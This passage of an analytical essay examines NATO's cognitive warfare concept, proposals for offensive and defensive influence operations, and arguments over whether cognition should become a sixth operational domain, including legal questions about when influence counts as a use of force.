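The concept did best on coherence and worst on the measurement criteria. Deppe and Schaal noted that a military concept has reasons to be broad, since leaving out a method of attack could leave a gap in defences. For research, they proposed a narrower definition that requires three things: the attacker seeks to change how the target thinks, the action is part of a hostile contest above or below the threshold of war, and technology enables or amplifies the action. The technology condition may exclude little, since it could cover even a printing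 press. They also suggested treating cognitive warfare as a tactic within hybrid warfare.

The 2025 wording resolves some of their objections. It is short, and it does not depend on emerging technology, so researchers can look for cases in present conflicts. It also separates cognitive warfare more clearly from the functions that serve it, and a commentary in Small Wars Journal (2026) recommends NATO's definition to American policymakers for this reason. The objection to the word "warfare" still stands, and Krewson herself calls it "somewhat misleading" because military strength alone cannot solve the problem.

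The new wording does not solve the problem of measurement and may make it worse, because it describes a contest but gives no way to tell who is ahead. In March 2026, Rushing, Hersch and Xu still found cognitive warfare inconsistently defined and difficult to evaluate. The CCDCOE paper responds to Deppe and Schaal with a model of five things that hold an institution together, including trust and shared standards of truth. According to ComplexDiscovery, the paper says that these five things cannot yet be measured.

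### Defence and offence

The STO keeps its studies defensive, but the Chief Scientist and others want NATO to conduct cognitive warfare too. Allied Command Transformation (ACT) reported that its 2022 workshops concluded, among other things, that NATO should "seize the initiative" in the cognitive dimension. In July 2024 ACT gave the concept two practical aims, to make the Alliance more resilient and to develop its ability to compete. None of these statements specifies what NATO may do to a foreign population or who may order it.

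In a proposal that is not NATO policy, Krewson and Clarke would divide the work between a "Sovereign Shield" and an "Alliance Sword". The shield is the defence of each country's own population. Civilian institutions would lead it, because an army that polices its citizens' beliefs has abandoned the values it is supposed to defend. The sword is an offensive effort against adversaries, led by the Alliance's military and relying mainly on true information from an openly named source. They would allow deception only against military opponents, never against NATO's own publics or the press.

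They borrow the case for offence from a theory of cyber conflict, which holds that a side that only responds to constant attacks permanently gives up the initiative. They also want the North Atlantic Council to set political limits in advance, so that staff can act in peacetime without seeking consensus each time. Their model is air policing over the Baltic, where the Council does not meet to approve every interception. Limits on messaging would be harder for the Council to write, because an interception involves a visible aircraft and ends when the aircraft leaves, while a message can keep spreading and reach unintended audiences.

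### Escalation, democracy and evidence

Continuous operations could provoke an adversary to escalate. Krewson and Clarke acknowledge that scholars disagree about this risk, but argue that exposing an adversary's actions and teaching people to recognise manipulation are among the least escalatory things NATO could do. That argument covers only the mildest part of their plan. They also want to force authoritarian governments, which they consider more brittle than they look, to spend effort on controlling information at home. A government that fears for its survival may see even true messages as escalation.

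Another objection is that democracies would come to resemble the states they oppose. Krewson and Clarke answer that their adversaries depend on hidden manipulation, while NATO would speak openly. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, under which people may receive information "regardless of frontiers". This defends open disclosure well but does not cover the deception they would allow against enemy forces. Krewson has written that information has no borders, so a false story meant for enemy soldiers could easily reach citizens of NATO countries, whom the rules are supposed to protect.

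They also ask why governments are more willing to bomb a society than to send its people a social media post. The comparison is strong in a war or on the brink of one, because accurate information might prevent deaths. It is weaker in peacetime, when much of the proposed activity would take place and the usual alternative to a post is to send nothing.

There is little evidence that influence operations work, so Krewson and Clarke warn that doctrine that promises too much persuasion will lose credibility the first time it is assessed. Their alternative, promising to raise the adversary's costs, could have the same problem. Russia already spends heavily on controlling what its citizens read and watch, so NATO would need to estimate how much of that spending its own messages had caused.

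## Should cognition be a sixth operational domain?

### The proposals of 2020

Hervé Le Guyader first proposed a sixth domain to NATO in early 2020, in an essay on the military use of neuroscience for an ACT study of warfare in 2040. He recalls in his chapter of the volume by Claverie and colleagues that the essay's first recommendation was to make the "human mind" NATO's next domain. He also wanted whatever replaces NATO's AWACS radar planes in 2035 to deal with threats from nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science.

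ACT asked for a sequel in the form of fiction, which Le Guyader wrote with the American author August Cole. In one scene a professor tells the general in charge of ACT that a cognitive domain would "look cool and make headlines" but bring only brief relief. The professor wants a Human Domain instead, covering everything that defines people as individuals and structures their societies. He lists more than twenty fields that adversaries study to find weaknesses, from psychology and law to religious studies and voting systems.

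François du Cluzel's study for ACT's Innovation Hub was partly intended to give ACT's commander arguments for or against recommending a new domain. Both the November edition (NATO Innovation Hub, 2020) and the January edition (du Cluzel, 2021) say that it is time to recognise the Human Domain. ACT sponsored the study, but a disclaimer attributes the study's views to discussions on the Hub's forums, not to ACT or the member nations.

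Le Guyader and du Cluzel both think a cognitive domain would be too narrow. Le Guyader asks whether it would cover threats from biotechnology and nanotechnology, and whether people and communities are more than their cognitive capacities. Du Cluzel argues that NATO's failure in Afghanistan showed how poorly its forces understood foreign societies, and he wants anthropologists, historians and psychologists to work with the military.

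Du Cluzel's own definition weakens the distinction between a human domain and a cognitive one. He tentatively defines the Human Domain as a sphere in which operations aim to control people's decisions and behaviour by "targeting the cognitive capacities of individuals and/or communities". Biotechnology would fall within that definition only when someone used it to affect thinking, so his Human Domain is a cognitive domain under a broader name. Le Guyader's version is wider, but so wide that it is hard to say what would fall outside a Human Domain commander's authority.

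Paul Ottewell, a Royal Navy officer, argued for the narrower version in *Defining the Cognitive Domain* in December 2020. He argues that sailors conduct maritime warfare in the maritime domain, but "human warfare" has no agreed meaning. For his main argument, he defines a domain as a large space in which forces manoeuvre and whose control is vital to their mission. Leaders in a democracy, he reasons, need public support to take and sustain emergency measures, so an adversary who shapes public opinion can stop a country from responding to a threat. He therefore considers the public's collective perception vital ground.

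This shows why public opinion matters in war, but a country also needs money and fuel to respond to a threat, and nobody proposes a financial or energy domain. Ottewell's domain also includes much of civilian life, such as student exchanges and the BBC's international reputation, which he counts as ways of projecting soft power within it. A broadcaster whose reputation depends on its independence has good reason not to want its work described as manoeuvre in a warfighting domain.

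### Six criteria for a domain

Le Guyader turned to six criteria for a domain by Patrick Allen and Dennis Gilbert, who wrote them to support their own candidate, an "information sphere" that includes cyberspace. According to the abstract of their paper, *Qualifying the Information Sphere as a Domain*, neither NATO nor the US Department of Defense had an official definition of a domain at the time. Le Guyader says both men were at Johns Hopkins University, but according to the biographies published with the paper, only Allen worked there, while Gilbert worked for the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton.

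Le Guyader says that the Human Domain clearly meets all six criteria but does not go through them one by one. The Swiss officers Hofstetter and Jossen assess cognition against each criterion, and the last column of the table below gives their findings.

| Criterion | Reason to think cognition meets it | Hofstetter and Jossen's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Forces need unique capabilities to operate there | Influence campaigns need psychologists, linguists and local experts | Debatable, because people use the same mental faculties in every domain |
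| No other domain fully contains it | None of NATO's five covers all perception and judgement | Met at present, but an information domain might contain it |
| Friendly and opposing capabilities can both be present | Two sides can compete for the same audience | Debatable, because conflicting states of mind meet inside individuals |
| A side can exert control over it | A government can restrict what its people read and hear | Debatable, for the same reason |
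| It offers synergy with other domains | A deception can draw defenders away from a landing beach | Clearly met |
| It allows asymmetric action across domains | A small force that achieves surprise can defeat a much larger one | Clearly met |

Control is the hardest of these to apply to cognition. A navy controls a strait when it can use the water and keep the enemy out. A government that censors the news controls what people hear, but they may still disbelieve it, and nobody can physically keep an idea from reaching a person. This difficulty does not rule cognition out, because control at sea is also a matter of degree, but a naval commander can at least gauge that control by counting the ships that got through.

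The last two criteria exclude very little. Finance would meet both, since freezing a state's bank accounts can reinforce a naval blockade and hurt a stronger army. NATO has not adopted the six criteria. Under its 2022 definition, the members agree on a list of domains.

### The Human Domain and the second criterion

Le Guyader chooses between his two candidates using the second criterion, that a domain may not be fully contained in another. Cognition is part of what makes people human, so the Human Domain would contain the cognitive domain and "probably" disqualify it. He adds that there can be only one sixth domain.

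This argument against a cognitive domain works only if one already accepts the Human Domain, and whether NATO should recognise that domain is the question under discussion. None of NATO's five existing domains contains cognition, so the argument does not rule out adding a cognitive domain to the current list.

The same rule is a bigger problem for the Human Domain. Le Guyader writes that the human and social sciences "embrace, encompass all of the five existing domains", and calls the Human Domain the "womb" from which the others come. If it literally encompasses land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, all five fail the second criterion and NATO is left with one domain. If he means "encompass" only loosely, in the sense that people build the ships and give the orders, then being encompassed in that sense could not disqualify a cognitive domain either.

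His question about biotechnology is better, because an attack on the body can impair judgement without any message. But such attacks do not require a Human Domain, because NATO forces already protect themselves against chemical and biological agents, which also act on the body, without a domain for them.

### Hofstetter and Jossen's case against a cognitive domain

Hofstetter and Jossen treat multi-domain operations as a model in the sense defined by the philosopher Herbert Stachowiak. A model represents something, leaves out part of it and serves particular users for a particular purpose. The users here are mainly commanders and planners at the operational level, who look days to years ahead. A new domain is justified only if it helps them plan and conduct operations.

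They argue that these planners act on physical things, even when they hope to change minds. An air force can bomb a power station, but it cannot act directly on the enemy's will. Bombing helped make the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević capitulate in 1999, but it did little to weaken civilian morale in the Second World War or in Ukraine. A planner's model should therefore include the places where forces act, but not the state of mind they hope to produce. The two officers borrow the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's comparison of war to a wrestling match and point out that a wrestler in a chokehold loses consciousness, however strong his will.

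The wrestling image supports their argument less than they want, because few wars continue until one side is physically incapable of resisting. Most defeated governments give up while they still have soldiers and weapons. The bombing examples could support either side. They show that physical destruction is an unreliable way to change minds, which an advocate could cite as a reason for planners to study minds more closely. But they are still right on the narrower point that a domain is supposed to identify which forces commanders can employ, and that knowing morale matters does not do this.

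Their second argument adds a seventh criterion. Dividing war into domains is useful only if it makes planning simpler, so a domain should contain "a significant number of internal actions compared to actions across domains". Land and air meet this criterion because most of what an army does depends on other actions on land, and most of what an air force does on other actions in the air. Each staff can do much of its work separately and then coordinate the rest.

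Hofstetter and Jossen argue that cognition does not qualify as a domain because its effects belong with the operations that produce them. An ambush on land and a deception at sea both depend on surprise, but a planner gains nothing by separating them from army and navy operations and grouping them together. The two writers also assign the people affected to existing domains: soldiers, sailors and pilots to their own, and civilians to land. Assigning civilians to land because they live there is a formality, since most of the world's computer servers are also on land and NATO did not put cyberspace under its land commander.

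Le Guyader's best reply is that the existing domains overlap too. Aircraft take off from land or ships, ships dock in harbours, and satellites contain computers. This would rebut a requirement that domains be separate, but Hofstetter and Jossen require only that the connections within a domain outweigh those across its borders. Because their criterion is a matter of degree, the useful test is cyberspace, which NATO already accepts as a domain and which overlaps with all the others.

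### Trying the seventh criterion on cyberspace

Neither side applies the criterion to cyberspace, but applying it to two hypothetical cyber operations tests their arguments. In the first, an intruder steals emails from a defence ministry, staff close the breach, and the intruder finds another way in. The moves and countermoves all take place on networks, and specialists on both sides can plan them with little thought for terrain or weather. In the second, an intruder disables an air-defence network ten minutes before bombers cross the border. The target and timing both depend on the air operation, and the intrusion is useless if the bombers are late.

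Cyberspace does well on the first kind of operation and badly on the second. Military networks also carry the orders of armies, navies and air forces every day, which adds a huge number of connections between cyberspace and the other domains. A strict count might well disqualify cyberspace as a domain. Michael Kreuzer argues in The Strategy Bridge's *Cyberspace is an Analogy, Not a Domain* that it never was one.

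Suppose a rumour spreads that an allied army is about to abandon a town. The mayor denies it, the adversary produces a forged evacuation order, and the army invites local journalists to its barracks. This exchange is also largely internal, because each side is responding to what people believe. Hofstetter and Jossen would call it an information operation, which travels through other domains. But by that standard the stolen emails crossed domains too, because they passed through cables on land and under the sea.

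Cognition still meets Hofstetter and Jossen's criterion less well than cyberspace does. Besides rumours and denials, a cognitive domain would include surprise, deception and fear of bombardment, which cannot be planned apart from the troops, ships and aircraft that cause them. But the difference is one of degree, and Hofstetter and Jossen do not say how many internal actions are "significant". Their criterion gives a good reason to doubt a cognitive domain, but it cannot settle the matter while NATO keeps a domain that might fail the same test.

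### An information domain or a cognitive dimension

Hofstetter and Jossen suggest that an information domain would be a more obvious addition. It could cover propaganda and counter-propaganda, including the rumour about the town, while surprise on the battlefield would stay with the forces that achieve it. Allen and Gilbert wanted something similar, and Switzerland already has such a domain. But NATO's 2022 doctrine rejects information as a domain, so advocates would have to persuade the members to reverse that position and add the domain.

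The other option is to keep cognition as a dimension. *A Primer On The Functional Trinity Of The Information Environment* favours a strong version of this, in which cognition becomes the leading dimension of the information environment and a larger part of officers' training. Du Cluzel unintentionally supports this option too when he writes in his study that a cognitive attack may be happening "in any or all of these domains", which suggests that cognition cuts across them.

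Kreuzer traces "domain" in its present sense to *Joint Vision 2020*, an American planning document from 2000, and notes that domains were previously called dimensions. The distinction matters today because NATO assigns forces and staffs to domains but not to dimensions. The most serious weakness of leaving cognition as a dimension is that, although every staff must consider it, it may end up with nobody in charge.

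### Attention, forces and money

Advocates also make a practical case that does not depend on any definition. Du Cluzel writes that declaring a sixth domain would raise awareness among members that have not noticed how conflict is changing, and would start the process by which NATO develops doctrine, organisation, training, equipment and personnel for a new task. He also points out that China's military already has a concept of cognitive domain operations. NATO needs to understand how its adversaries organise their thinking, but it can counter a Chinese operation without copying the category.

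Shortly before NATO's June 2025 summit in The Hague, Marcus Kolga, the founder of the monitoring group DisinfoWatch, urged the alliance to recognise the information and cognitive domain. Kolga (2025) also wanted NATO to let members count the cost of defending it towards their commitment to spend 5% of national income on defence. His main example is the delay of American aid to Ukraine in 2024, which he blames on a small group of Republicans in Congress who echoed Russian state media. He says Ukrainians died because of the delay. That is probably true, but Congress was also deadlocked over security at the Mexican border, so it is hard to say how much of the delay Russia caused.

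Kolga would treat journalists, human rights defenders, exiled activists and disinformation researchers as essential to defence. Defence funding could help some of them, but it would also make it easier for Moscow to dismiss the reporters who received it as NATO's mouthpieces.

When some American officials wanted to make the electromagnetic spectrum a domain, partly because responsibility for it was fragmented, TaoSecurity's *Domain Creep Maybe Not* (2015) objected that nobody should create a domain to solve problems of complexity or bureaucracy. On this view, domains exist to make thinking about war clearer. The same objection applies to the practical case for a cognitive domain, which rests on other benefits of the label, such as releasing funds and impressing ministers.

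### When influence becomes a use of force

Stratagem's *Cognitive warfare and the use of force* argues that a legal problem should be resolved before NATO considers the domain any further. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state. Article 51 allows a state to defend itself, alone or with allies, if an armed attack occurs. If NATO treats cognition as a domain of war, some actions in it could presumably count as acts of war, and members would need to know which ones.

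Lawyers faced a similar problem with cyberattacks, which only manipulate computer code. Many settled on a test of physical effects, under which a cyberattack can be a use of force if it directly and intentionally causes significant death, injury or destruction. The usual example is the Stuxnet attack, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. Stratagem argues that the test does not transfer to influence campaigns. Russia's campaign around the 2016 American election caused no significant physical effects. Even if influence campaigns contributed to the attack on the US Congress on 6 January 2021, they did so indirectly, through the choices of the people who took part.

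Some cases would be closer to the threshold. If an adversary hacked into a dam and opened its gates, and the flood killed people downstream, the attack would meet the threshold. Suppose instead that the adversary sent a false alert that the dam had burst, and people died in a crush on the only bridge out of town. Lawyers could argue either side, because the deaths would be physical, immediate and perhaps intended, but would result from the townspeople's own decisions. A campaign to change how the same people vote would not come near the threshold, however much it damaged their country.

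The uncertainty is a weaker objection to a sixth domain than Stratagem suggests. A government that received the false alert would have to decide how to classify it whether or not NATO had a cognitive domain. Recognition would not lower the legal threshold either, since many military activities in recognised domains, such as sea and air patrols, are not uses of force. International law also forbids coercive interference in another state's internal affairs, so a government can sometimes call an influence campaign unlawful without calling it an attack. The real risk is political, because leaders who have declared public opinion an operational domain may find it harder to treat a hostile campaign as a matter for the police, the courts or the press.

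### Which benefits need domain status

Most of what advocates of a sixth domain wanted in 2020, including research, a military concept and teaching, has begun without one. The first reason du Cluzel gave for declaring a domain was to raise awareness, which no longer requires a declaration. He himself warned that declaring a domain takes a long time and that NATO should concentrate on responding quickly.

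Funding does not clearly depend on the label either. NATO leaders' Hague declaration, adopted five days after Kolga's article, lets members count up to 1.5% of national income toward their spending commitment for purposes that include civil preparedness and resilience. A programme that teaches people to recognise manipulation could plausibly qualify. The unmet requirements for strategic communications also suggest that members are held back more by a lack of willingness or funds than by the lack of a separate domain.

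The remaining argument for recognising cognition as a domain is organisational. Recognition could bring a staff with clear responsibility, a place in operational planning and assigned forces, much as cyberspace gained an operations centre after NATO recognised it. NATO could do much of this without recognition by giving information operations staff authority over activities whose main purpose is cognitive, as Krewson and Clarke propose. Recognition would add political weight to such a change and might help where years of workshops have not. However, the early record of cyberspace gives little reason to expect quick results, and a separate cognitive staff could encourage other staff to leave the subject to it.

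### NATO's position

NATO's 2025 texts still listed five operational domains. The Chief Scientist's report, which is not official policy, confirms that cognition is not one of them. It places the cognitive dimension within multi-domain operations, as part of the information environment, so planners are already supposed to consider it.

Some people in NATO's communications community want cognition treated as a separate domain. Tanna Krewson, the architect of the approved concept, spoke at the NATO Communicators Conference in September 2025. In an article, she reports that the conference's message was that NATO must take the cognitive threat seriously, "treating it as a contested domain in its own right". This was a call from a conference, not a decision by governments. In the same article, Krewson writes of a cognitive "dimension" and says that adversaries can pursue cognitive warfare "through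 any domain". She makes recommendations on people, training and capabilities but does not recommend changing NATO's list of domains.

The terminology was still unsettled in 2026. In January Giordano wrote that the decisive terrain in modern conflict is often how people perceive and decide, rather than a physical place. In June an American commentary in Small Wars Journal called the cognitive domain a "viable and valuable operational arena", but also said that it can influence operations in every other domain. NATO is not alone in its uncertainty. The commentary cited a finding by the Senate Armed Services Committee that the Pentagon lacks strategic clarity about the subject.

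ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, still describes the cognitive domain as a "debated candidate" in its report on the CCDCOE's 2026 paper. That description carries less authority than a NATO text would. NATO would most naturally announce a decision to recognise cognition as a domain in a summit declaration, as it did with cyberspace.
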